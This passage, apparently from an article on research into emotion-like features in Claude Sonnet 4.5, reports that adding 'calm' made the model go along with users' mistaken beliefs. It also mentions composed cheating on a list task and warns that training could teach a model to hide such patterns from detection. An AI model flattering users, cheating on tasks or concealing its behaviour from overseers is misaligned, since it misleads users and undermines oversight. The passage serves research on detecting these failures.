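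Calm can also cause problems. When Sofroniew and colleagues added "calm" to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it became more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs. They also warn that penalizing emotional language could teach a model to hide the underlying pattern, which would make cases like the composed cheating on the list task harder to catch. Developers could check for this by giving a model contradictory tests before and after training it for composure and comparing how often it reports that the task can't be done.
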